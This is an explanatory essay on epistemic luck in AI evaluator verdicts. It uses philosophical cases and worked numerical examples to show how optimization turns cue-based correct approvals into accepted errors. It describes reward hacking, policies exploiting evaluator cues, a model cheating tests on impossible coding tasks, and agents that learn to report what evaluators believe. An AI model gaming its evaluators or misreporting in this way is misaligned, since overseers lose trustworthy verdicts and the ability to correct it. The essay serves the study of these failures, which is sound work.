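# Epistemic luck in evaluator verdicts under optimization pressure

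## What it means for an evaluator to be right by luck

Philosophers use the term "epistemic luck" for the ways someone can hold a true belief by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the example of a student who guesses "C" on a multiple-choice question and happens to be right. The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates describes a jury that reaches the correct verdict because a skilled speaker persuaded it or because it believed hearsay. He denies that such a jury has knowledge, even though its verdict is correct.

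People and programs that judge the work of AI systems can be in the same position as that jury. An evaluator may separate good outputs from bad ones without a mistake by relying on something that merely accompanies good work, such as fluent prose. This doesn't matter if the verdicts serve only as a record of past work, since they are correct. But developers also use verdicts to train the system that produced the work, and that system may learn to win approval by producing fluent prose without the good work.

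### Policy, evaluator and optimization pressure

In machine learning, a policy is a system that chooses what to do or produce in a given situation. The policies discussed here are AI systems that developers train or select to produce outputs that an evaluator will approve. For example, a coding assistant might receive a bug report and return a patch, which is a small set of changes to the code. A good patch fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. Only some of the assistant's patches are good, and its developers want more of them to be.

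An evaluator is whatever judges the outputs, and its judgment is a verdict. In code review, the evaluator is a second programmer who reads each change and approves or rejects it before it enters the shared program. A test suite can also be an evaluator, running the changed code and comparing the results with the expected ones. Other evaluators include a reward model, which is a network trained to score outputs the way people would, and a language model instructed to grade the change. Every verdict has a basis, which is what it actually rests on and may differ from the reasons the evaluator gives afterwards.

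Suppose a reviewer judges a hundred patches. Ninety are good and happen to have careful comments explaining the code. The other ten are bad and have no comments. She approves the patches with comments, rejects the rest, and gets all hundred right. The comments are a cue, a feature that correlates with quality in the patches she saw but does not make any patch good. Her ninety approvals are correct, but they are lucky verdicts because she would also have approved a broken patch with the same comments.

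Optimization pressure is any training, search or selection that makes highly approved outputs more frequent. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes many patches, the evaluator scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to write patches like the high-scoring ones. A developer can also leave the assistant unchanged, have it write fifty patches for each fault and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods select for the evaluator's approval. If the evaluator is the comment-reading reviewer, they make comments more common, and they make working repairs more common only to the extent that patches with comments are more likely to work.

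Goodhart's law began as an observation about monetary policy. It originally held that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Strathern later gave the law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

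*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful under optimization, and that the outcome depends on the measure, the choices open to the policy and the environment. AI judges can nonetheless fail like the comment-reading reviewer. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that language-model judges can come to reward fluency over outcome, and it uses the false-pass rate, which measures how often a judge passes failed work, to track how far a judge has deteriorated.

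### Why a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge

Until 1963, most philosophers who study knowledge thought that knowing something meant having a justified belief that was true. Justification means having good grounds, and it was supposed to rule out lucky guesses. But ordinary good grounds only make a claim probable, and if knowledge required more than that, nobody would know much about the world. A justified belief can therefore be false. It is a small step from there to see that a justified belief that would otherwise have been false can turn out to be true by coincidence.

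*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) presents two cases in which a justified true belief falls short of knowledge. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job and, unknown to him, he also has ten coins in his pocket. He validly inferred a true belief from strong evidence, but that evidence was about the coins in Jones's pocket, while the belief is true because of the coins in his own.

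An older example is even simpler. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) considers looking at a stopped clock that he believes is going, when it happens to show the right time. He concludes that he has a true belief about the time "but not knowledge". Hetherington (2018), in *Knowing What Knowing Is*, traces the case to a book Russell published in 1948 and adds specific times. In his version, the clock stopped at 9:12 yesterday, and you walk past it at 9:12 today. Had you walked past at 9:20, you would have formed a false belief in the same way and with the same confidence.

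A code reviewer can be right by luck, like someone who reads a stopped clock at the moment it shows the correct time. Suppose she sees a green mark on the test server's dashboard and approves the patch. The dashboard has been reliable for months, so she has reasonable grounds for trusting it. But the server crashed last night, and the mark is left over from yesterday. Today's patch happens to be fine, but it had no influence on the colour of the mark.

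Few epistemologists now accept that justified true belief is enough for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. Many tried to save the old account by adding a condition, and in 1994 Linda Zagzebski explained why these repairs kept failing. For any added condition that a false belief can meet, one can start with a justified false belief that meets it, then change the story so that the belief is true by coincidence. The result is a new Gettier case. A firm that lengthens its review checklist has the same problem. As long as a bad patch can occasionally satisfy the whole checklist, a good patch can satisfy it for reasons unrelated to its being good.

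### The archer and the fake barns

Luck can enter at different points, which the philosopher Duncan Pritchard illustrates with an archer named Archie. In one version of the story, from *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010), Archie shoots with skill, a freak gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back onto the target. Although Archie is skilled, the arrow hits because of the wind. Pritchard calls this intervening luck, because the wind comes between Archie's ability and his success.

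In the other version there is no wind. Archie picks a target, shoots with skill and hits it. He doesn't know that every other target on the range has a forcefield that would have repelled his arrow. He could easily have failed, just as he could with the gusts. But this time his skill produced the hit, and Pritchard readily credits him with an achievement. Pritchard calls this kind of luck environmental because it lies in the surroundings.

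The fake barn case applies the second version to belief. In an example that goes back to Alvin Goldman in 1976, Henry drives through a county without knowing that its roadside is full of barn façades, fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn in the county and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true, his eyesight and the light are good, his reasoning contains no false step, and nothing interferes with his view of the barn. But if he had looked at almost any other structure along that road, he would have been wrong.

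A reviewer can meet either kind of luck. She might approve a patch because she misreads one line as a check that prevents a division by zero. The line prevents nothing, but a library elsewhere in the program happens to catch the error. This is the same kind of luck as in the case of Archie and the two gusts. Or she might read a patch flawlessly, with a method that finds every fault of the usual kinds, while someone is planting a new kind of fault that no reading of the patch could reveal. She happens to open the one clean patch in the queue, where her method works, but it would have failed on the others.

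Most philosophers who first considered the case thought it obvious that Henry does not know he is looking at a barn, and the case did much to discredit theories on which a generally reliable process is enough for knowledge. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, agrees with them and concludes that knowledge requires protection from luck as well as the exercise of ability. Ernest Sosa disagrees. He holds that knowledge is belief that is true because of the believer's competence, as a good shot hits because of the archer's, and that Henry's belief qualifies. He thinks Henry lacks something further, reflective knowledge, which is a competent grasp of the fact that his belief is competent. John Greco argues instead that abilities are relative to surroundings, so Henry does not have the ability to recognize barns in that county. Pritchard finds this strained, pointing out that a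 pianist in a room that might flood at any moment is still exercising her ordinary ability to play.

The dispute is harder to dismiss because it also arises in less outlandish cases. Kelp (2011), in *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology*, describes one that could happen in a shop. Gina, a diamond expert, holds a handful of stones. One is a real diamond, and the rest are fakes made by a secret new process and detectable only through elaborate laboratory work. She picks a stone at random, tests it by a method that detects every older kind of fake, and correctly declares it real. Kelp thinks it would be unwise to grant her the authority to tell a buyer that the stone is real.

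That seems right, whichever side is correct about the word "knowledge". A buyer who is about to take Gina's word on the next ten stones has little need to settle whether she knew about the first. The overseer of an AI system's training, the person or team who must decide how far to trust the evaluator, is in the same position. Sosa may be correct that a competent verdict in treacherous surroundings counts as knowledge of a sort, but the overseer would still have reason to worry about the surroundings.

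### Safety, sensitivity and basing

These stories rely on the phrase "could easily have been wrong", which philosophers usually explain in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things might have gone, and the actual world is the way they did go. A world is nearby if it differs little from the actual one. A world in which Henry turns his head a moment later and sees a façade is nearby, while one in which a demon feeds him hallucinations of the countryside is far away.

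An improbable error can still be close, in the sense that little about the world would have to change for it to happen. Pritchard's example is a woman who holds a ticket in a fair lottery with very long odds and concludes, before hearing the result, that she has lost. She is right, and she was very unlikely to be wrong, but hardly anything would have to change for her ticket to win. If she had read the result in a reliable newspaper, a misprint might well have been more probable than a win, but more about the world would have had to be different for her to be misled. Pritchard argues that this is why people grant that she knows she lost when she reads the result, but deny it when she relies only on the odds. They tolerate no error in close worlds, tolerate it in remote ones, and tolerate it by degrees in between. How close is close enough remains vague, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy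 notes that this makes some alleged counterexamples hard to judge.

A verdict is safe if it could not easily have been false, given the basis on which the evaluator formed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* (2011) associates this condition chiefly with Timothy Williamson, Pritchard and Sosa. A reviewer might approve a correct sorting function after trying it on three short lists. Her approval is correct but unsafe if the assistant very nearly submitted another draft that would have passed on the same lists but fails whenever a list contains the same number twice.

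An approval is sensitive if the evaluator would not have approved the output on that basis had it been bad. Robert Nozick defended a condition of this kind for knowledge in 1981. A reviewer can make her approval of a patch sensitive to a reported crash by writing a test that reproduces the crash, confirming that the test fails on the old code, and running it again on the patched code. If the patch had not fixed the crash, the test would have failed again and she would have rejected the patch.

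Neither condition requires that the evaluator attend to the right thing for the right reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this further failing with Ingrid, who has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and believes the neighbourhood is dangerous only once a black cat crosses the street. She has good reasons, but her belief does not rest on them. A verdict is properly based if it rests on what makes the output good, and not merely on something the evaluator happened to notice when better reasons were available. Suppose two reviewers have the same full test report on a patch. One works through the report and approves. The other approves because she likes the tidy comments, but cites the report when asked why, so both her verdict and her stated reasons match the first reviewer's.

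Sometimes none of this matters. Someone who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want the number who will answer "Vienna", however they arrive at it. An overseer who only needed to grade a finished batch of patches could take the same attitude. But Edward Craig has argued that the concept of knowledge exists to mark out good informants, people whose word others can take, and Pritchard observes that "reliable informant" can mean either someone who has a reliable ability or someone it is in fact wise to rely on. Henry has a reliable ability, but it is not wise to rely on him in that county.

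Moreover, nobody in the story puts up façades in response to what Henry takes for a barn. A policy under training, by contrast, produces the outputs that the evaluator will judge next, and training shifts those outputs towards whatever the evaluator has approved so far. What besides correctness must a verdict have for an overseer to rely on it while developers train a policy against it?

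## How optimization turns lucky correct verdicts into false ones

Training an assistant to win approval from the reviewer who judges patches by their comments can fill her queue with patches that have the comments but lack working code, and she will approve those too.

No single author seems to have made the whole argument that optimization will turn lucky correct verdicts into false ones, so the argument below combines several sources. Machine-learning researchers have studied errors in automatic checks, and philosophers have studied why pursuing a simplified measure can do harm, mostly without using the vocabulary of epistemic luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) uses that vocabulary, but for a different kind of luck, in which AI systems act correctly while explaining their actions wrongly.

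### The argument in steps

1. The evaluator approves outputs because they show a cue. In the tested outputs the cue goes with quality, but it does not make an output good.
2. Some possible outputs show the cue and are bad, and the evaluator would approve them.
3. Optimization makes approved outputs more frequent, whether they are good or bad.
4. The policy can reach bad outputs that show the cue, and they cost it less than good ones.
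5. The evaluator keeps judging by the cue while the policy changes.
6. Therefore, with enough optimization, bad outputs make up a growing share of what the evaluator approves, and an evaluator that tested as accurate becomes inaccurate.

Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to score answers by their length. Selecting for high scores will produce longer answers without improving them, because length doesn't make an answer good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this possibility, which is premise 1 in a different setting.

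If a cue doesn't make an output good, some further fact would have to keep it off the bad ones. Usually nothing does, which is premise 2. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use the term "accepted error" for a bad output that the evaluator approves. An example is code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs that the tests omit. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the reward.)

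The same paper states premise 3 most exactly. It writes the training objective as the probability that the check accepts a response, averaged over tasks. Let p_G be the probability that the policy gives a correct response and p_H the probability that it gives an accepted error. The paper assumes that the check never rejects correct work, so the objective is p_G + p_H. Because the objective depends only on this sum, it "makes no distinction between correct responses and hacks", where "hacks" means accepted errors.

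*Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checks, supports the part of premise 4 about reach. It calls a wrongful acceptance exploitable when the policy can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior that triggers it. The closest source for the other part, about resources, is Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, which studies a model where limited resources force a choice between what a measure tracks and what it leaves out. Neth's main results concern a measure that never changes, and Moya and colleagues also hold the check fixed, so both rely on premise 5 as well.

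*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the checks researchers use to judge robots, comes closest to this conclusion. It points out that a policy optimized against a score moves towards inputs that the checker scores wrongly, because those inputs score highest, and that researchers measure a checker's agreement rate before anything has searched for the checker's mistakes.

### Two evaluators with the same test results

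Suppose a coding assistant writes 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. Careful comments appear in 54 of the correct patches and in 4 of the 40 wrong ones.

The cue evaluator approves every patch that has comments. It approves 54 of the 60 correct patches, a true-positive rate of 90%, and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. Its verdicts are correct for 90 of the 100 patches, with 54 correct approvals and 36 correct rejections. Of its 58 approvals, 93.1% are correct.

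The content evaluator checks whether the code works and errs at random 10% of the time. On average it also approves 54 of the correct patches and 4 of the wrong ones, so all four figures match the other evaluator's. An overseer who saw only these results would have no reason to prefer one evaluator to the other.

Suppose the developers now train the assistant against the cue evaluator, and the assistant learns to put comments on every patch. The evaluator then also approves the 42 patches that previously had no comments, of which 6 are correct and 36 are wrong. Approval rises from 58% to 100%, but the share of correct patches is still 60%, so the evaluator's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. If the share of correct patches then drifts down to 30%, accuracy also falls to 30%, while approval stays at 100%.

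The assistant has no such option against the content evaluator. This assumes it gets one attempt per task, because repeated attempts would give it more chances to benefit from even random errors. If a share c of its patches is correct, the evaluator approves a share 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c of all patches, so the assistant can raise its approval rate only by raising c. When 90% of its patches are correct, the evaluator approves 82% of all patches, and 81 of every 82 approvals, or 98.8%, are right.

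| Situation | Patches correct | Patches approved | Approvals that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either evaluator, at the test | 60% | 58% | 93.1% | 90% |
| Cue evaluator, comments on every patch | 60% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Cue evaluator, after correctness drifts down | 30% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Content evaluator, after training | 90% | 82% | 98.8% | 90% |

The 0.8 in the formula is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, or Youden's index. Gupta and Joshi explain that this index sets the strength of the training signal as long as errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing about a response except whether it is correct. Both evaluators score 0.8 at the test, but the cue evaluator's errors are systematic because they depend on the comments. Once every patch has comments, the evaluator's unchanged rule accepts all of them, so both rates are 100% and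 the index is zero.

At that point the evaluator's verdicts no longer push correctness up or down. Common training methods compare several responses to the same task, and if all of them earn the same reward, they provide no training signal. The fall from 60% to 30% must therefore have another cause. A penalty on long computations would produce it if working out the right repair takes longer than guessing. The evaluator contributes to the fall only in that its verdicts no longer counteract such pressure.

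The two stages also make different verdicts false. When the comments spread, the evaluator starts approving the 36 wrong patches that it had correctly rejected, but only because they lacked comments. The correct approvals begin to turn false only when correctness drifts and the assistant submits broken patches for bugs that it used to fix. The evaluator approves these patches because of the same comments as before.

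### What the policy is selected for

The example shows optimization increasing accepted errors rather than selecting for lucky verdicts. Between the test and the spread of the comments, the cue evaluator's lucky approvals rose only from 54 to 60, while its accepted errors rose from 4 to 40. After the drift, lucky approvals fell to 30 and accepted errors rose to 70.

A lucky verdict is correct by definition, and a lucky approval earns the same reward as one based on careful reading. Optimization pressures the policy only to win approval. Lucky approvals matter because the evaluator bases them on the same thing as its approvals of incorrect work, in this case the comments. An evaluator that gives many lucky approvals is therefore open to exploitation, though the policy may or may not learn to exploit it.

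The loose wording probably owes something to essays such as *Goodhart's Curse*, which explains a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay claims that an agent that optimizes a proxy for some true value will "implicitly seek out" the places where the proxy is higher than the value. It adds that this requires no ill will. In its example, someone chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their worth are typically off by $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates are typically off by $100. Someone who wants a good action and picks the highest estimate will probably get one of the bad five, since at least one of them is likely to be greatly overestimated.

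The policy does not need to understand the evaluator to exploit its errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing automatic checks before training begins, assumes that the policy never sees the check's source code. Repeated reward feedback is enough. In the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant describes the process as adverse selection. Training discourages the misrepresentations that the human rater catches and encourages the ones she misses, so misrepresentation that began by accident can become more sophisticated.

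Moya and colleagues work out when this selection makes the outputs worse. Let p be the share of responses that the check accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. As training raises p, every kind of accepted response becomes more common, including correct ones, but as it raises q, a larger share of them are wrong. Correctness falls when p times the rate at which q rises exceeds (1 − q) times the rate at which p rises. For instance, suppose p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 30%. Correct responses then fall from 54% to 49% of all responses, but the developers would see only the rise in acceptance.

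Two things can increase q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Accepted errors earn reward in proportion to how common they already are among accepted responses, so they tend to reinforce themselves. The paper calls this hack bias. The second is leakage, where a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. For example, an assistant might learn to write comments from well-commented correct patches, and so get better at making wrong patches look convincing. Leakage can also be negative, when the changes that favour correct patches over rejected ones work against accepted errors. If this effect outweighs hack bias, q shrinks, so an imperfect evaluator can do good, at least for a while.

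*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a harsher result about AI systems that answer questions. An honest system reports what it believes, while an "evaluation simulator" reports whatever the evaluator believes to be true. When the evaluator is right, both can give the same answers and earn the same rewards. When the evaluator is wrong, only the honest system loses reward. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, there is a risk, but no certainty, that the agent is one. The mistakes must be learnable because an agent can't simulate mistakes that have no pattern it can pick up.

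### When the collapse happens and when it does not

An evaluator collapses as the cue evaluator did only if four conditions hold together. The policy must be able to show the cue without the quality. Doing so must be easier than producing good work. Search must be able to reach such outputs, and the evaluator must keep judging by the cue. Each of these conditions can fail, though people often present the argument as if they held automatically.

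**The cue can be separated from quality.** Suppose instead that a separate tool wrote the comments, documenting only code that had passed thorough tests, and that the assistant could not add its own. The assistant could then get more comments only by writing more working code. The reviewer would still judge by comments, but training against her would improve the patches.

A weaker tie between measure and goal can also hold under optimization. *Goodhart's Curse* says that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the effect, but it describes a case where the effect does little harm. Two positively correlated quantities follow a joint bell curve, and only one is visible. Choosing the option with the highest visible value is still the best way to get a high value of the other, though the other will be less extreme. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*,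 El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is enormous. Optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal in the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful in the strong form. Long-tailed gaps, where enormous values are less rare, favour the strong form. In the patches example, the stage where correctness stays at 60% resembles the weak form, and the drift to 30% resembles the strong one.

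**Producing the cue alone takes fewer resources than producing the cue with quality.** Neth describes a university department that maximizes its number of publications. At first this helps its research. But time is limited, and eventually the department publishes many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. The model behind the example comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved in 2020 that if every desirable feature uses up resources, maximizing a measure eventually drives every feature it ignores to the lowest possible level, because any resources still going to an ignored feature could slightly increase a measured one.

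Optimizing a measure that ignores part of what matters can still leave someone better off than when they started. Neth supposes that value is the sum of two features, x and y, that the measure tracks only x, and that resources allow only combinations for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Maximizing x pushes y down to zero and x up to about 4.25. Total value then falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but rises slightly from 4 for someone who started with 2 of each. Neth concludes that optimizing the measure ends below the starting point if some ignored feature contributes so much that nothing could make up for losing it. These results concern the long run and don't show how soon the decline begins.

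The cue evaluator ignores correctness. If correct code took the assistant no more effort than wrong code, nothing would push it to give up correctness, and the decline would stop at 60%. If the easiest way to get the cue were to do the work properly, training would raise correctness. For example, a reviewer might approve patches that come with a convincing account of what caused the bug. If the assistant found it easier to track down the real cause than to make up a plausible one, her cue would serve the developers well, no matter how little she checked the account.

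If the policy never produces an error that the checker would accept, training cannot reinforce it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which built deliberate errors into automatic checks, found that the harm from rewarding an irrelevant behaviour depended mainly on how common the behaviour was at the start and how well it aligned with real correctness. Gupta and Joshi conclude that when the policy cannot trigger a checker's errors, accuracy declines gradually or the errors stay within bounds. One of their cases is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which they say found that false approvals by a test suite already in use did not grow during training.

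This is the least reassuring way for the argument to fail, because whether optimization reaches an evaluator's errors depends on the policy as much as on the evaluator. A policy may be too weak to trigger an error that a later version could trigger easily. A developer whose evaluator has held up against one assistant should therefore be slow to trust it with a more capable one.

**The evaluator stays fixed.** This condition no longer holds if several approved patches fail in use and the reviewer stops giving credit for comments and starts running the code. Broken patches with comments then lose their reward, and training discourages them. If she only switches from comments to another cue, such as patch length, the assistant can learn to exploit that cue instead.

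Neth considers two alternatives to sticking with a failing measure. One is to keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this leads to the best possible outcome under certain assumptions, but it requires knowing at every stage how much each feature matters, and Neth observes that people who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy. The other is to stop as soon as things get worse. This requires only an overall sense of whether things are improving, but it doesn't guarantee improvement, since the decline may begin at once. Someone also has to notice the decline, and to anyone who watches only the reviewer's own approval rate, the collapse in the example looks like steady progress from 58% to 100%. Occasional use of a trustworthy check does not fully solve the problem either, since Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which frequent consultation prevented a collapse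 but the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply this kind of argument to a case in which false approvals could be very harmful. They examine a plan to let AI agents take over more and more of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Human researchers would review the agents' work and use it to judge whether the next system is safe to deploy.

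Much of this research consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which humans judge with systematic errors. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a much more capable one. Training agents on human feedback for such tasks optimizes their research to look correct to human judges. The paper infers that the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and the paper sets deliberate sabotage aside.

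The paper supports this inference with reasoning and reports no experiment of its own. It cites failures in current systems, including Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that are impossible to solve. But somebody caught these mistakes, and the paper says that many errors of this sort are still fairly easy to catch. The examples show that trained agents produce work that only looks right, but they cannot show that the mistakes cluster in the places reviewers are unable to check.

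The word "concentrated" also covers two different outcomes. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 100 research reports, and reviewers would catch 15 of them and miss 5. If training removes only the 15, the share of mistakes that reviewers miss rises from 25% to 100%, but the research has improved and reviewers miss no more mistakes than before. Things get worse only if training also produces new mistakes that reviewers miss, so that the 5 become, say, 12. The reasoning makes the first outcome very likely wherever training on feedback works at all. The second depends on the conditions for collapse, especially whether a convincing but wrong report is easier to produce than a right one. That seems plausible for questions on which human judgment is poor, but the paper supports it only with the general claim that optimization pressure could make errors harder and harder to spot.

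In most sciences, later experiments can correct reviewers' feedback by exposing earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment research this correction may come too late, because if an assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This is a reason to think that the evaluator will stay fixed for as long as it matters.

One commenter objected to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary that the same team posted on the forum LessWrong, because they expect people to know that AI-generated research contains errors, even if they can't say where, and to trust all of it less. Millions of such papers might then persuade people no more than thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be wasted effort, with little false confidence. This is a fair point about how people read evidence they distrust, but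 they still have to decide how much to discount it, and they will go by the errors they have found. If training removes those errors and leaves the others, the research will seem to deserve more trust over time whether or not it does. Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, argues that part of the problem is easier to supervise than the paper suggests, because engineers can measure whether they have tested a system in the situations that matter.

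The paper proposes research tasks that would allow a test, where the work is hard for a novice to judge but easy for an expert. One could train an agent on novices' approval, have experts identify the true mistakes in its work before and after training, and count how many the novices miss. A rise in the number of missed mistakes would support the worrying version of the claim, but a rise only in the proportion missed would not. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) studies AI agents working on alignment, but on problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score. It cites Bowkis and colleagues for the warning that its results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

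## The view that measured accuracy is enough

The simplest view is that, besides being correct, a verdict needs to come from an evaluator with a good track record. On this view, an overseer should measure how often the evaluator is right and, if the rate is high enough, rely on its verdicts. She doesn't need to know what they are based on. The philosophical theory behind this view is reliabilism.

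### From reliable minds to reliable computers

Alvin Goldman set out the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He observed that beliefs people regard as unjustified come from processes that often produce false beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, while beliefs they regard as justified come from processes that mostly produce true ones, such as perception, memory and good reasoning. He concluded that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The process may sometimes fail, and the believer need not know how it works or even that it is reliable. For example, a child can have justified beliefs about what she sees without knowing how vision works.

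Goldman added a condition about neglected evidence. Roughly, a belief is not justified if another reliable process available to the believer would have led her to drop it. This counts against a reviewer who approves a broken patch because of its comments when she could have run the code. But it doesn't count against her lucky approvals of good patches, since running the code would have confirmed them. A reliabilist can accept that result, because on that theory justification depends on the reliability of her method, and most of what it approved in the test was good.

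Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, whose calculations are too long and intricate for anyone to follow step by step. Their computational reliabilism holds that researchers may trust a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. They accept four kinds of evidence of reliability. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can test whether the results hold when the model's assumptions change. They can also look at the past successes and failures of similar methods, and draw on experts' knowledge of the field.

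These indicators make the view considerably stronger than trust in a test score. A firm that looked only at the comment-reading reviewer's hundred verdicts would trust her. If it also stripped the comments from a few good patches and sent them back to her, it would see her reject work she had just approved. The view is also practical. Nobody can follow all the computations inside a large reward model, so an overseer who insisted on doing so could never use one.

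### Why training tolerates random errors

Engineers have another reason to consider measured accuracy enough. Training uses thousands of verdicts, and if the errors are random, they weaken the training signal without changing its direction.

Youden's index (J), the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, measures how much signal is left. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1, and one that decides by tossing a coin has a J of 0. If J is negative, the evaluator approves bad outputs at a higher rate than good ones.

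If an evaluator approves 90% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, and each approval earns a reward of 1 and each rejection 0, a good patch earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.1. Common training methods subtract the average reward of all attempts at the same task. If 60% of the attempts are good, that average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so a good patch scores on average 0.32 above it and a bad one 0.48 below. With a perfect evaluator, the average would be 0.60, and good and bad patches would score 0.40 above and 0.60 below it. The imperfect evaluator multiplies both of these differences by 0.8, which is its J (0.9 − 0.1).

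The same holds for any share c of good attempts. Good patches score J(1 − c) above the average and bad ones Jc below it. As long as J is positive, training pushes towards good patches, but more weakly than with a perfect evaluator.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how J affects a whole training run. In this model, the share of bad responses shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero, and grows until bad responses take over if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise therefore slows learning without changing its eventual outcome. At a J of 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress as it would without noise.

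They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's results as the truth and randomly flipped some of them at set rates. They did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

| J | Bad programs approved | Good programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
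|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved even when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs, and it lost nearly all its ability once J fell slightly below zero. Both results fit the theory. But no noisy run caught up with the clean one, and according to the paper, the runs were too short to show whether any would.

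The two settings with a J of 0.3 also show that J alone does not determine how well training works, since false approvals did more damage than false rejections. The paper's formula can account for this. The training method divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a reward counts for more when rewards vary little. When most programs are wrong, a checker that never approves a bad one rarely gives any reward, so its rewards vary little. At the model's starting accuracy, the formula makes the signal from that checker more than twice as strong as the signal from the checker that approves 70% of bad programs. In theory, the second checker works better late in training, because false rejections slow the removal of the last errors.

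Errors that arise naturally in real test suites can be as harmless on average as injected ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of false approvals declined in one of three families of runs and stayed flat in the other two, even in a continuation twice as long. This fits the theory's prediction that the share would not grow, but the runs have not yet shown false approvals dying out, as the theory predicts they eventually should.

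### Where the experiments disagree

Lv and colleagues (2025) found even more tolerance in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward. Averaged over all questions, J was 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. When the rewards for half the questions were inverted, J was zero and training failed, as Rad and colleagues would expect. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted, even though J was 0.4, which should only have slowed its training.

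Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the same factor J to correct for the noise. One of their corrections subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. For the evaluator that approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, an approval becomes worth (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 1.125 and a rejection −0.125. A good answer then receives 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average and a bad one 0, as with a perfect evaluator. However, individual rewards vary more, especially when J is small. A second correction avoids this division and requires only the rate of false rejections.

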